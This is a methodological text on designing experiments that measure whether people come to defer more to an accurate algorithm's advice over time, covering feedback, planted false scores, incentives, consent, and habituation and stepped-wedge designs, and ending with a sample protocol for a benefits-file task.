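Whether participants get feedback determines what the experiment tests, because people seem to adapt to an adviser's record only when they learn the right answers. At work, people often don't learn them. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice arrive late, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that some historical or personal questions are never settled.

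| Feedback | What people can learn | Version of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, after every file | The algorithm's record, where it fails, and their own accuracy | Confirmed good performance raises deference |
| Delayed, as a total after each block of 20 | The record, but not where the algorithm fails | A known good record raises deference |
| Partial, only on files they investigate | The record on those files | Experience raises deference under office conditions |
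| None | What they notice in the files themselves | Use alone raises deference |

Partial feedback can make a good algorithm look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications contain an error, and the algorithm correctly classifies 95% of the faulty applications and 95% of the sound ones. It flags 95 faulty applications and 45 sound ones. A caseworker who investigates only those finds that the algorithm was right on 95 of 140, or 68%, which is below her own accuracy of 75%. If half the applications contained errors, as they might in an experiment, she would find it right on 95% of the flagged ones. An experimenter who wants to imitate the office must therefore make errors as rare as they are there.

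An earlier experiment tested the effect of immediate feedback while keeping the algorithm the same. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) recruited 800 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and then 711 through Prolific, and asked them to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first judged 12 couples alone, including two for practice. They then saw the same couples again with predictions from a model that was about 79% accurate, and could revise their answers. Some learned the real outcome after each couple. Some saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the model's predictions, either overall or for that couple.

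Feedback raised the weight of advice in both experiments, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations in the first and 0.10 to 0.44 in the second. Charts of the overall factors had a smaller effect in the first experiment (0.01 to 0.29) and no clear effect in the second (−0.08 to 0.26). Charts for individual couples had no significant effect in either experiment. People's trust in the model seems to have depended more on seeing outcomes than on being shown its reasons.

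It is doubtful that the extra reliance helped participants. The model's predictions alone reduced their average absolute error by 14.6%, and predictions with feedback reduced it by 18.5%. But the bonus depended on squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. On that measure, feedback made no detectable difference in the two experiments combined (p = 0.92). Ahn and colleagues found that feedback led people to make more extreme predictions, some of which were badly wrong.

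Their analysis does not establish their claim that feedback made trust grow from case to case. They found that people who relied more on the model for one couple also tended to rely more on it for the next, which can happen without any rise in average reliance. The same analysis gives better evidence that feedback can reduce trust. After following a prediction that turned out worse than their own, people with feedback relied less on the model for the next couple, while people without feedback did not. With only ten scored cases and a single model, the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of long experience or about how people respond to algorithms of different quality.

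An experimenter who can use only one kind of feedback should choose it to suit the research question. Good performance is most likely to raise deference when feedback is immediate, so a null result there would count heavily against the hypothesis. Partial feedback is better for predicting what will happen in a particular office. Either design would benefit from a group without feedback, which shows how much deference grows from use alone. In the photograph task by Kovach and colleagues, which apparently gave no feedback on individual rounds, people's use of the advice did not visibly change over 160 rounds.

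### Planting the errors

An algorithm that is right on 95% of 120 files makes six mistakes. If the experimenter falsifies six more scores, it makes twelve, and its accuracy falls to 90%. Participants who learn the right answers then see a less accurate algorithm than the experiment was supposed to show them. Suppose the caseworker starts with an estimate of 60% and gives that estimate the weight of ten cases. After 120 files, she would put the algorithm's accuracy at 92.3% without the planted errors and at 87.7% with them. If she has other work waiting and stops checking once her estimate reaches 90%, the planted errors alone would keep her checking.

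The experimenter can keep the error count right by making the planted errors the algorithm's only errors. Six wrong scores in 120 files then give an error rate of exactly 5%. Timing remains a problem, because an error revealed on file 40 still lowers the trust that the experimenter measures on file 60.

Six planted errors are too few to measure how often any one person follows wrong scores. Someone who follows 30% of them in the long run has a 12% chance of following none of the six. The experiment therefore has to compare groups. Adding many more errors would spoil the algorithm's record of accuracy. In the art and skin data that Liu reanalysed, for example, five of the 24 recommendations were wrong, so the AI was right only 79% of the time.

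The files with false scores also have to be equally difficult at each stage of the experiment. In a trip-planning experiment with 258 people, final accuracy on wrong-advice cases ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, and more complex plans seemed to make people more vulnerable to bad advice. But much of this apparent vulnerability reflected errors people were already making before they saw the advice. When Liu controlled for their earlier accuracy on the same cases, the effect of complexity was no longer significant (p = 0.119).

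The experimenter can prepare two sets of six files, A and B, and give each set to half of the participants tested early and half of those tested late. If everyone got set B last, and people without scores found it harder than set A, the extra mistakes would look like growing overreliance. Each file should also appear with its correct score for some participants, to show how often people follow good advice on the same evidence.

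### Three ways to protect the experience

The simplest remedy is to give no feedback on the planted files. Participants would soon recognize these files if only they lacked feedback, so the experimenter has to withhold it on other files too, for example on 24 files of which only six have false scores. Anthis and colleagues withheld all results in the phase that measured reliance, to prevent learning. This doesn't help when participants spot the error themselves, as anyone who sees both payslips will. Only careful participants will therefore lose trust after the first planted error, so by the sixth error their experience will differ from that of careless ones.

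Another remedy is to put all the false scores in a final block, so that participants complete their experience before seeing any of them. But this measures deference only once, and when people are most tired. If six of the last 30 scores are false, the algorithm is also at most 80% accurate in that block, and people may notice. The experimenter should randomise the order of the files and analyse each person's response to the first planted error separately, since no earlier one can have influenced it.

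Testing different people at different points avoids most of these problems. One group sees the false scores at the start, another after 40 files and a third after 120, so nobody sees them twice. Comparing the groups shows how deference develops, but the design needs three times as many people to measure deference at each point with the same precision, and the experimenter has to assign people to the groups at random.

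The best design for this hypothesis combines the last two. All participants, however long their earlier experience, finish with the same short block of files containing the false scores, and feedback stops when that block begins. A change in deference can then come from the earlier experience but not from errors the experimenter revealed along the way.

### A sudden drop in quality

Liu's framework of November 2026, the Resilience Stress Test, is a model for such a block. It establishes how well people perform with an AI, makes the AI's advice worse at a known moment and tracks what happens. Performance at each later stage, q(t), is divided by performance before the change, q₀:

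p(t) = q(t) / q₀.

The lowest value of p measures how deep the loss was. The average shortfall below 1 measures how much people lost over the whole period, so it distinguishes a brief dip from a lasting collapse.

Liu applied this to public data from 100 people who made 30 chess decisions with an AI's advice. For one group, the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth decision. This group chose good moves in 69.6% of decisions 11 to 20, 20.8% of decisions 21 to 25 and 32.8% of decisions 26 to 30. Over the last ten decisions, they kept an average of 38.5% of their earlier performance. Their first answers, given before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop, so the advice caused the decline, not harder positions or tiredness.

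Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored about 20% after the change, and at first the participants did hardly better. This does not show that good experience had made them overreliant, because people whose habits never changed would also do worse when the advice got worse. To test the hypothesis, an experimenter would have to put people with little and with long experience through the same drop in accuracy and compare how much their performance fell. A drop from 80% to 20% is also so steep that people may notice it within a few cases. A block in which 24 of 30 scores are still right is closer to ordinary work.

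The framework's reporting rules carry over well. For the benefits task, the experimenter would state in advance:

- the outcome to protect, which is correct decisions on the files with false scores
- the baseline, from people who judge those files without a score
- the change, in this case six false scores in 30
- the two halves of the block, to separate an early loss from later adaptation
- the records of effort, such as which documents people opened
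- the share of correct scores that people follow, so that rejecting everything does not count as success.

The choice of baseline can change the result. When Liu used the first 20 chess decisions as the baseline instead of the second ten, the share of performance that people kept rose from 38.5% to 44.3%.

### Pay, length and tiredness

Pay affects how much a mistake matters to participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 experiments in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results.

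Low pay can make following advice rational even for someone who would do better alone. In the model by Holstein and colleagues, a person accepts the AI's answer if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β),

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and working out the answer feels like losing a penny. The person should then accept advice that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than her own judgement. An experiment with tiny bonuses may therefore find a lot of deference that higher stakes would remove.

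Paying people to work independently can lead them to enter the AI's answer after choosing to solve the case themselves. Holstein and colleagues gave some of their 180 participants a bonus for correct answers that they worked out themselves. The share of cases on which people accepted the AI's answer outright fell from 50.5% to 13.0%, but accuracy did not improve (64.3% without the bonus and 63.2% with it). The rate at which participants chose to solve a case themselves but then entered the AI's answer rose from 17.3% to 45.4%, and some admitted doing this for the money. A bonus limited to cases on which the AI's confidence was low worked better, with 19.9% reliance and 65.3% accuracy.

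Another option, which Kaur and colleagues suggest, is to reward accuracy when the AI is wrong. In this experiment, participants would then know to expect wrong scores and would be paid to look for them. It is better to pay the same amount for every correct decision and deduct the same amount for every wrong one, in all groups.

Long sessions tire people, and tired people check less, whatever they think of the algorithm. Participants in Kovach and colleagues' experiment could pause after every 20 rounds, and their accuracy showed no clear trend over a session that lasted a median of 40 minutes. But they were judging photographs, which took seconds. At a minute each, 120 benefits files would take two hours, so the experimenter needs shorter files or several sessions. To detect tiredness, the experimenter can include a few files without a score in every block. If people also get faster and less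 accurate on those files, the algorithm is not the reason.

### Participants with their own chatbot

An online participant can ask a chatbot about the file, and the chatbot may catch the false score. The best evidence suggests that this is rare. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their work on Prolific. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. The true figure could be higher, because the histories did not cover other chatbots. In surveys from mid-2025, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found signs of AI use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk.

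A low rate of chatbot use does little harm if it is the same in every group. Suppose 30% of people would follow a false score, and 5% of participants use a chatbot that catches every error. The measured rate of following the false score is then 28.5%. But Sehgal and colleagues found that chatbot use was more likely in longer and better-paid studies. If 15% of the people with long experience used a chatbot, their measured rate would be 25.5%, and experience with an accurate algorithm would seem to have made people more careful.

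Technical barriers help only a little. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) describes an experiment that disabled copying and pasting, but notes that a chatbot on a second device is much harder to detect. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended answers, while half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers like those in the benefits task. Asking people not to use AI is easy and may work, since none of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked not to showed signs of using it. The experimenter can also log when people leave the page, and repeat the most important comparison in a supervised room.

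### Consent and debriefing

Planted errors are meant to mislead, so participants should know in advance that the study involves some deception. Jones and colleagues disclosed this in the consent form and promised a full explanation at the end. They also warned participants that the adviser might sometimes be wrong. Such a warning probably lowers deference somewhat, but it does so equally in all groups and makes the deception milder.

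Nobody should lose money because the experimenter lied to them. Participants can receive the full payment for every file with a false score, whatever they decided, as long as they learn this only afterwards. The experimenter should ask whether they suspected any false scores before explaining the deception, because afterwards participants may claim they had known. The debriefing should then list the false scores with the correct answers and explain that the experimenter chose the algorithm's accuracy. Otherwise, after two hours with a nearly perfect score, people may carry their new trust over to the next system they use.

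## Assigning people to different amounts of experience

Suppose an experimenter gives every participant an accurate algorithm's scores for 120 benefits files, but plants a few false scores in every block of 20. People follow 30% of the false scores in the first block and 50% in the last. Experience with the algorithm could explain the rise, but so could fatigue, since people may read less carefully after two hours, or harder files later in the session. Practice might also make people better at spotting errors such as a salary counted twice, which would hide a real rise in deference.

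Dropout can raise the curve even if no one's behavior changes. Suppose half of 200 participants follow 20% of the false scores and the other half follow 40%, for an average of 30%. The first half read more carefully and take longer, so 60 of them give up before the last block, compared with 20 of the others. The remaining 120 participants follow an average of 33%.

Because measuring one group more often does not help, the experimenter needs to randomly assign people to different amounts of experience with the score. Everyone must judge the same number of files before the last block and the same files in it.

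### Four effects of the same advice

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Maggie Wang and Mike Baiocchi of Stanford University define four effects that such an experiment can estimate. Write Y_t(past, now) for the average outcome in period t. The first entry is 1 if people had the advice in every earlier period and 0 if they never had it. The second is 1 if they have it in period t and 0 if they don't. Then

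global effect: τ_t = Y_t(1, 1) − Y_t(0, 0)

immediate effect: δ_t = Y_t(0, 1) − Y_t(0, 0)

habituation effect: Δ_t = Y_t(1, 1) − Y_t(0, 1)

skilling effect: λ_t = Y_t(1, 0) − Y_t(0, 0).

The global effect compares people who have always had the advice with people who have never had it. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because Y_t(0, 1) cancels when the two are added.

The split between immediate and habituation effects comes from *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019). One of its examples is a programme that sent American households a monthly report on their energy use. The first report lowered consumption, but habituation worked against this immediate effect, making it much smaller after a few more reports.

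The outcome for the deference hypothesis is the primary measure chosen earlier, the share of files with a false score that people mark for investigation. The table gives invented results for four groups. People who don't see the score judge the same files, and the experimenter records the score they would have seen.

| Group | First block | Sixth block |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the score | 10% | 14% |
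| Has the score for the first time in this block | 30% | 38% |
| Has had the score all along | 30% | 50% |
| Has just lost the score | – | 18% |

In the sixth block, the immediate effect is 24 percentage points, the habituation effect 12, the global effect 36 and the skilling effect 4. An experimenter with only the third group would have seen a rise of 20 points and might have credited all of it to experience. In fact, 4 points appear even among people who never saw the score, perhaps because they are tired. Another 4 appear because a false score now misleads newcomers more than it did in the first block. Only the remaining 12 come from having had the score before. Wang and Baiocchi write the change in the global effect as

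τ_t − τ_1 = (δ_t − δ_1) + Δ_t,

which here is 36 − 20 = (24 − 20) + 12.

The hypothesis is about the habituation effect. For this outcome, the effect is how much more often people follow wrong advice because they have had the algorithm's advice before, with tiredness, practice at the task and the difficulty of the files held equal. Despite its name, it can include the effects of learning from a good record, complacency and lost skill as well as habit.

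It also measures a change in deference, even if nobody gives a first answer before seeing the score. Wang and Baiocchi call a decision "yielding" if the person would have gone against the recommendation without seeing it but follows it after seeing it. In the sixth block, 14% of people mark the files unaided, while 50% of those with long experience mark them after seeing a 9, so at least 36% must be yielding, compared with at least 24% of newcomers. These shares are exact if seeing a 9 never makes anyone less likely to mark a file. If it makes some suspicious people less likely to do so, the true shares are higher, and the 12-point difference may misstate how much yielding has grown.

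### When the effects have opposite signs

Wang and Baiocchi usually measure a desirable outcome, such as the share of correct decisions, so a positive effect is an improvement. If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, the advice makes decisions worse at first, but they improve as people learn to use it. For such a tool, they recommend realistic training before anyone uses it on real cases, or an interface that is easier to learn.

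If the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative, the benefit wears off. When the two are the same size, the global effect is zero, and a trial that measured only the global effect would make it look as if the tool makes no difference. The benefit may wear off because users stop checking the scores and follow wrong ones, or because they get annoyed and ignore right ones. These problems need different remedies, but they can't be distinguished from the signs of the effects alone. Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews. Measuring responses to right and wrong advice separately gives more direct evidence.

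The skilling effect helps to explain a habituation effect. If people who have just lost the score also do worse than people who never had it, some of their deference may come from poorer reading. Liu and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in a reading-comprehension experiment with 168 people, in which they took an AI away before the last three problems. People who had used the AI solved 76% of those problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had it, a skilling effect of −13 percentage points. As in their fraction experiments, those who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, so some of the gap may not be lost skill.

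Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, published between January 2023 and June 2026. At least some people in every trial used the algorithm repeatedly, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined either whether its effect changed with use or whether it persisted after the algorithm was removed. An AI tool did the first round of coding and Wang corrected it by hand, changing the answer on this question for 36 papers or trials. Another reader might therefore count somewhat more or fewer trials, but would be unlikely to find a majority.

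### Always against never

The simplest experiment gives half of the participants the score on every file and the other half no score. In the review, 189 trials randomised individual people, and 124 of those kept each person in one condition throughout. Keeping each person in one condition is the most efficient way to estimate the global effect, because everyone contributes to the comparison in every period.

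But it can't test the hypothesis. In the sixth block of the example, the difference would be 36 points, and all of it could be immediate effect, with no habituation, if people had followed the false scores just as readily on the first day. Subtracting the difference in the first block doesn't solve the problem, because the global effect grew by 16 points, and 4 of those came from a change in the immediate effect.

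Another 65 trials used a crossover, in which people change condition partway through. Suppose half start with the score and lose it, while the others start without it and then get it. The comparison after the change is between newcomers and people who have just lost the score:

Y_t(0, 1) − Y_t(1, 0) = δ_t − λ_t.

In the example, this is 24 − 4 = 20 points. Without a group that never had the score, the experimenter would not know that the true immediate effect is 24 points. A crossover is therefore safe only if earlier use has no lasting effect, which is the assumption the experiment is meant to test.

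### Tossing a coin for every case

Many experimenters instead decide at random, for each case, whether to show the advice. Each person is then compared with herself, so differences between careful and careless people largely cancel out. This works well only if what happens on one case doesn't affect the next, so it fails if experience matters.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release defendants before trial. The judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who sees scores in half of cases might pay them little attention in order to treat all defendants alike, but come to rely on them once they appear in every case. The trial could not show how the judge would have behaved if every case had come with a score.

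Raji and Liu assume that a judge becomes readier to follow the score as the share of earlier cases shown with a score rises. Let b be the readiness of a judge who has seen no scores, a the increase when every case has a score, and ρ the average difference between the decision the score recommends and the one the judge would make alone. Showing the score on every case then has an effect of (b + a)ρ. Tossing a coin for each case to decide whether to show the score gives an estimate of (b + a/2)ρ, which is too low by aρ/2. With b = 0.3, a = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2, the true effect on detention is 14 percentage points and the estimate is 10.

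The error can also go the other way. If judges can act on only so many warnings and grow less responsive as they see more, a coin toss that withholds half of the warnings makes the score look more influential than it would be in full use. The model doesn't establish which of these happens in court. Raji and Liu also used the Wisconsin data to simulate judges, and changing how scores were distributed among them altered the estimated effect by up to tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because they had built the changing responsiveness into the simulated judges, this shows only how large the distortion could be.

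The original researchers had tested whether scores on earlier cases affected later decisions and found no sign that they did. Raji and Liu explain that this is weak reassurance because the test could detect almost no effect of this kind. It reshuffled the order in which the judge saw scores but kept the overall share the same. After many cases, the running share is close to one half in any order, so a judge who responds to the share behaves in much the same way throughout.

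### The size of the bias

Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for a person who drifts towards automation bias. When she sees the advice, her chance of agreeing with it is

q₀ + β_Z + β_S·S,

where q₀ is her chance of agreeing without seeing it, β_Z is the immediate rise and β_S is the carry-over from earlier use. S is a weighted average of how often she had the advice before, from 0 for never to 1 for always, with recent cases counting more.

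If the algorithm is right with probability μ and there are two options, each extra agreement turns a decision that would be right with probability 1 − μ into one that is right with probability μ. The effect of the advice on correct decisions is therefore

(2μ − 1)(β_Z + β_S·S).

Take an algorithm that is 90% accurate, an immediate coefficient of 0.1 and a carry-over of 0.2. In the long run, someone who always has the advice reaches S = 1, and the effect is 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.24. Someone who gets it on a random half of cases has an average S of only 0.5, so the estimate is 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.16. The experiment misses a third of the effect. If p is the share of cases with advice, the long-run bias is

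−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β_S = −0.08.

Automation bias, as defined in the model, improves decisions on average in this example because the advice is usually right. When the advice is wrong, the same person chooses the advised answer 30 percentage points more often than she would have unaided, but comparing people assigned by coin toss gives an estimate of 20 points. The experimenter could not tell that habituation accounts for 20 of the true 30 points and the first encounter for the other 10.

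A short trial has the same problem. The median trial in the review had 28 decisions per person. If each case counts nine tenths as much as the one after it, the true effect on correct decisions is about 0.23 by the last of 28 cases, but the estimate from the whole trial is about 0.13.

Wang and Baiocchi repeat the calculation for people who grow tired of an algorithm's mistakes (alert fatigue) and for people who learn when to trust it. In the first case, the coin toss overstates the benefit, but only by 0.008 when the algorithm is 90% accurate and the carry-over is −0.2. In the second, it understates the benefit by 0.10 when the carry-over is 0.2, however accurate the algorithm is. The experimenter doesn't know beforehand which way people will change, so there is no standard correction.

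### Experience first, then a common test

Two groups are enough to measure the habituation effect. One works through, say, 90 files with the score, and the other works through the same files without it. Both then judge an identical final block with the score. The rate at which the first group follows false scores in that block, minus the second group's rate, is Y_t(1, 1) − Y_t(0, 1), the habituation effect in that block. Both groups must learn the right answers to the earlier files in the same way, or the difference will partly reflect what feedback taught them about the task.

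Even then, the groups differ in more than their experience of the score, because the newcomers have practiced on 90 files without it. If that practice made them better at reading files, they will follow fewer false scores, and the habituation effect will include the effect of the practice that the other group missed. The estimate should include this difference if the question is how prolonged use of the score affects deference. To find out how much of the habituation effect is due to trust, the experimenter can have some people from each group judge the final block without the score. The experiment then has all four combinations of past and present advice, so it can estimate all four effects at that point.

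Newcomers also gain experience during the final block. Strictly, the immediate effect concerns only the first case with advice, but the block contains 30 files. Withholding feedback limits what people can learn about the score, but it doesn't stop them from forming a habit. If the two groups differ on the first false score but no longer differ by the sixth, an average over the block will understate the effect.

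Two studies described earlier gave all participants the same test but didn't estimate this effect. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone had already encountered the adviser before the final question, so there was no group without earlier experience for comparison. Wolczynski and colleagues did vary how much advice people received before the last two decisions, but they also told those who received less that the AI would give advice selectively. People may have responded to that policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of experience.

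### The stepped double wedge

A single test at the end doesn't show when deference grew. It could have risen over the first 20 files and then levelled off, or risen only after 80 files. Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge design measures the four effects repeatedly. It builds on the stepped wedge trial, common in medicine, in which groups start a treatment at different times. The double version also has groups that start with the advice and lose it at different times. Nobody changes more than once, which keeps each group's history simple.

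They choose the group sizes by a minimax rule, which makes the worst-case expected error as small as possible. The error here is the sum of the squared errors of the four effects over all periods after the first. For three periods and 240 people, the rule uses two constants:

c₂ = [1 + 1/(1 + √(2/3))²]^(−1/2) = 0.876

d₂ = [1 + 1/(1 + √(1/2))²]^(−1/2) = 0.863.

The number of people who never get the advice is

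N₀ = 240 / [1 + √(2/3)·c₂/d₂ + √(2/3)·(c₂ + 1) + √(1/3)·(c₂/d₂)·(d₂ + 1)] = 240/4.453 = 53.9.

The other group sizes follow from this one. The group that always has the advice gets √(2/3)·(c₂/d₂)·N₀ = 44.7 people. The two groups that start late get √(2/3)·c₂·N₀ = 38.6 and √(2/3)·N₀ = 44.0. The group that stops before period 3 gets √(1/2) times as many people as the group that always has the advice, or 31.6, and the group that stops before period 2 gets d₂ times 31.6, or 27.3.

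| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No score | No score | No score | 54 |
| Always | Score | Score | Score | 45 |
| Starts in period 2 | No score | Score | Score | 39 |
| Starts in period 3 | No score | No score | Score | 44 |
| Stops before period 2 | Score | No score | No score | 27 |
| Stops before period 3 | Score | Score | No score | 32 |

The rounded sizes add up to 241, so one group has to be one person smaller. The never-assisted group is the largest because it is the baseline for three of the four effects. People who have just lost the score are part of only the skilling effect, so the experiment needs fewer of them.

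In period 2, the experimenter can combine groups that have had the same history so far. She compares the 77 people with uninterrupted experience (the 45 who always have the score and the 32 who will lose it later) with the 39 newcomers. In period 3, she compares the 45 who have always had the score with 44 newcomers. Wang and Baiocchi's estimates exclude the people who started in period 2 from this comparison, but she can still use them. They have had one period of experience, so comparing them with the newcomers and the always-assisted group shows whether deference rises steadily or mostly at the start.

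The analysis has to distinguish how long the study has been running from how long a person has had the advice. Researchers usually analyse stepped wedge trials as if the treatment had its full effect from the first day and that effect never changed. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) shows by simulation that this causes serious errors when the effect depends on the length of exposure. The estimate is then a weighted sum of the effects after different lengths of exposure, according to *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025), so it would not show the growth that the hypothesis predicts. Letting the effect vary with the wrong measure of time can be worse still, and Lee (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, finds that it can even give an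 estimate with the opposite sign. Comparing group averages within the same period, as Wang and Baiocchi do, avoids both mistakes.

### What the extra information costs

| Design | Global effect | Immediate effect | Habituation effect | Skilling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always against never | Yes, with the most precision | First period only | No | No |
| Coin toss for every case | Biased if experience matters | No | No | No |
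| Experience, then a common test with the score | No | No | Yes, at the test | No |
| The same, with some people tested without the score | Yes, at the test | Yes, at the test | Yes, at the test | Yes, at the test |
| Stepped double wedge | Yes | Yes | Yes, in each period after the first | Yes, in each period after the first |

The double wedge divides people among several treatment sequences, so fewer of them contribute to the estimate of the global effect in later periods. With 240 people and three periods, about 73% contribute in period 2 and 41% in period 3. If only the global effect matters, it is better to compare people who are always treated with people who are never treated.

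Choosing between the wedge and a coin toss for every case means trading bias against variance. The wedge is unbiased, but it compares different people, so chance differences between them add noise. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs and compared their typical total error in estimating the average global effect. When people drifted towards automation bias, the wedge did better only above a certain number of participants: about 3,678 with a carry-over of 0.05, 833 with 0.1 and 175 with 0.2. Halving the carry-over makes this threshold four to five times as large, because the coin toss is then less biased and the wedge needs more people to reduce its noise enough to do better. The median trial in their review had 89 people, fewer than any of these thresholds.

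The wedge does better in longer trials if the carry-over is large enough. In the simulations, it outperformed the coin toss from about 19 decisions per person with a carry-over of 0.1, and from about 4 with a carry-over of 0.2. With alert fatigue, where the bias is small, a trial required about 5,827 people even with a carry-over of −0.2.

These thresholds are for the global effect. An experimenter who wants to estimate the habituation effect in a small study can't use the coin toss instead, because it doesn't estimate that effect unless she assumes a particular model of how people change. Her realistic alternative to the wedge is the common test. Suppose the share of false scores people follow varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. In period 3, a wedge with 240 people would estimate the habituation effect to within about 12.5 points either way, with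 95% confidence. Two groups of 120 and a common test would estimate it to within 7.6 points, which is precise enough to distinguish the 12-point effect in the earlier example from chance. The wedge is not. For testing the hypothesis, then, the wedge is worth using only if the timing of the change matters or there are many hundreds of participants.

### Randomising accuracy as well

A positive habituation effect would show that experience with the algorithm increases deference, but not that the algorithm's good performance is the reason. Wang and Baiocchi's framework compares having an algorithm with not having one, and their algorithm has a single level of accuracy. To test whether good performance increases deference, the experimenter must also randomly assign people to a good or a poor algorithm. Raji and Liu call for experiments of this kind, with several prediction systems in the same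 trial.

Suppose one group works through 90 files with a 95% accurate score and another with a 75% accurate one. Everyone then gets the same final block, with the same false scores. Each group has its own habituation effect, but the newcomers are the same people in both comparisons, so they cancel:

Δ_good − Δ_poor = Y(long experience, good) − Y(long experience, poor).

If the first group follows 50% of the false scores and the second follows 42%, better performance accounts for the difference of 8 percentage points. This comparison doesn't require a group without experience.

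The experiment needs a group of newcomers to show whether experience raised or lowered deference. If newcomers follow 38%, both kinds of experience raised deference, good experience by 12 points and poor experience by 4. If they follow 50%, good experience had no effect and poor experience lowered deference by 8 points. A group with no earlier conversations would have resolved the same ambiguity in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues.

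The effect of use alone may be larger than the 4 points seen with the poor algorithm, because seeing a quarter of the scores fail should make people more sceptical, which would offset some of that effect. A group that uses the good algorithm without feedback comes closer to showing the effect of use alone.

Crossing accuracy with the full double wedge would make the groups very small. With three periods and two levels of accuracy, the never-assisted group and the group that starts in the common final period can serve both levels, but each of the other four groups needs a separate version for each level. That makes ten groups, or 24 people in each if 240 are divided equally. An experimenter with a limited budget should give up the staggered changes before giving up the variation in accuracy.

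Testing the claim that deference grows more with an algorithm than with an equally good human requires one more group. In the final block, some newcomers would read that the scores come from an algorithm and others that they come from a consultant. These newcomers might respond differently from the start, so their responses no longer cancel out, and the comparison becomes Δ_algorithm − Δ_human, with four groups instead of two. With the same total number of people, its standard error is twice as large, so matching the precision of the simple habituation effect would take four times as many people.

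### What has to hold

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed throughout the trial. If an update improved the score halfway through, people who had used it from the start would have experienced two algorithms and the late starters only one. Their framework also assumes that the recommendation doesn't depend on the user. A chatbot that adapts to each person breaks this assumption, because long-term users and newcomers would receive different advice in the final block, and a difference between them could come from the advice. In the benefits task, the experimenter can prepare every score in advance. The false scores in the final block make the algorithm worse for everyone, so the comparison between groups remains fair.

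The design also requires that people not act on what they expect to happen later. Basse and colleagues warn that they can do so when they know their schedule. Someone who knows that she will lose the score after 60 files may keep practising on her own, which would make the skilling effect look smaller than it would after an unexpected loss. The experimenter can tell every group, in the same words, that the score may or may not be available in any block.

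One person's assignment must not affect another person's decisions. This is mainly a concern in workplace trials, because colleagues in a benefits office, for example, talk about which scores to believe, while online participants rarely meet. In such cases, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites, so that everyone at a site gets the same amount of experience.

Random assignment controls for tiredness, practice and difficult files, but it doesn't correct for unequal dropout. Judging 90 files without help is harder than judging them with a good score, so more of the careful readers may drop out of the group that starts without it. If they left at the rates in the opening example, the newcomers who reached the final block would follow 33% of the false scores instead of 30%, and the habituation effect would be underestimated by 3 percentage points. The experimenter should pay a large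 part of the fee for finishing, report how many people left each group, and check whether those who stayed in each group did equally well on a short test given before anyone saw a score.

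## A complete experiment, with sample size and analysis

A study of radiologists came close to testing the hypothesis. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. But the study had no comparison group that skipped the ten correct suggestions, so it cannot show whether seeing them made radiologists more likely to follow the wrong ones.

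A longer experiment has the same gap. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose over the five days, whether or not it adapted to people personally. Nobody first used the chatbot on day five, so the rise could also come from the changing topics or from answering the same questions every day.

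The experiment below adds that group. It is an illustration, with invented results, that uses the benefits task.

### The protocol

Participants work online for a little over an hour, at about half a minute per file.

1. Everyone judges ten files without a score and answers a few attention checks. The experimenter excludes inattentive people at this point and randomly assigns the rest to three arms.
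2. Everyone judges the same 100 files in random order and learns the right answer after each. The arms differ only in the score that accompanies the files.
3. Everyone forecasts how many of the next 20 scores will be right, and how many of the next 20 files they would judge correctly alone.
4. Everyone judges a test block of 20 files with scores and gets no feedback. Four of the scores are false.
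5. Everyone says what they think the study was about, whether they suspected any scores and whether they used outside help. The experimenter then explains the deception.

| Arm | Score during the 100 files | Score in the test block |
|---|---|---|
| 95% arm | Right on 95 | Right on 16 of 20 |
| 70% arm | Right on 70 | Right on 16 of 20 |
| First-time arm | None | Right on 16 of 20 |

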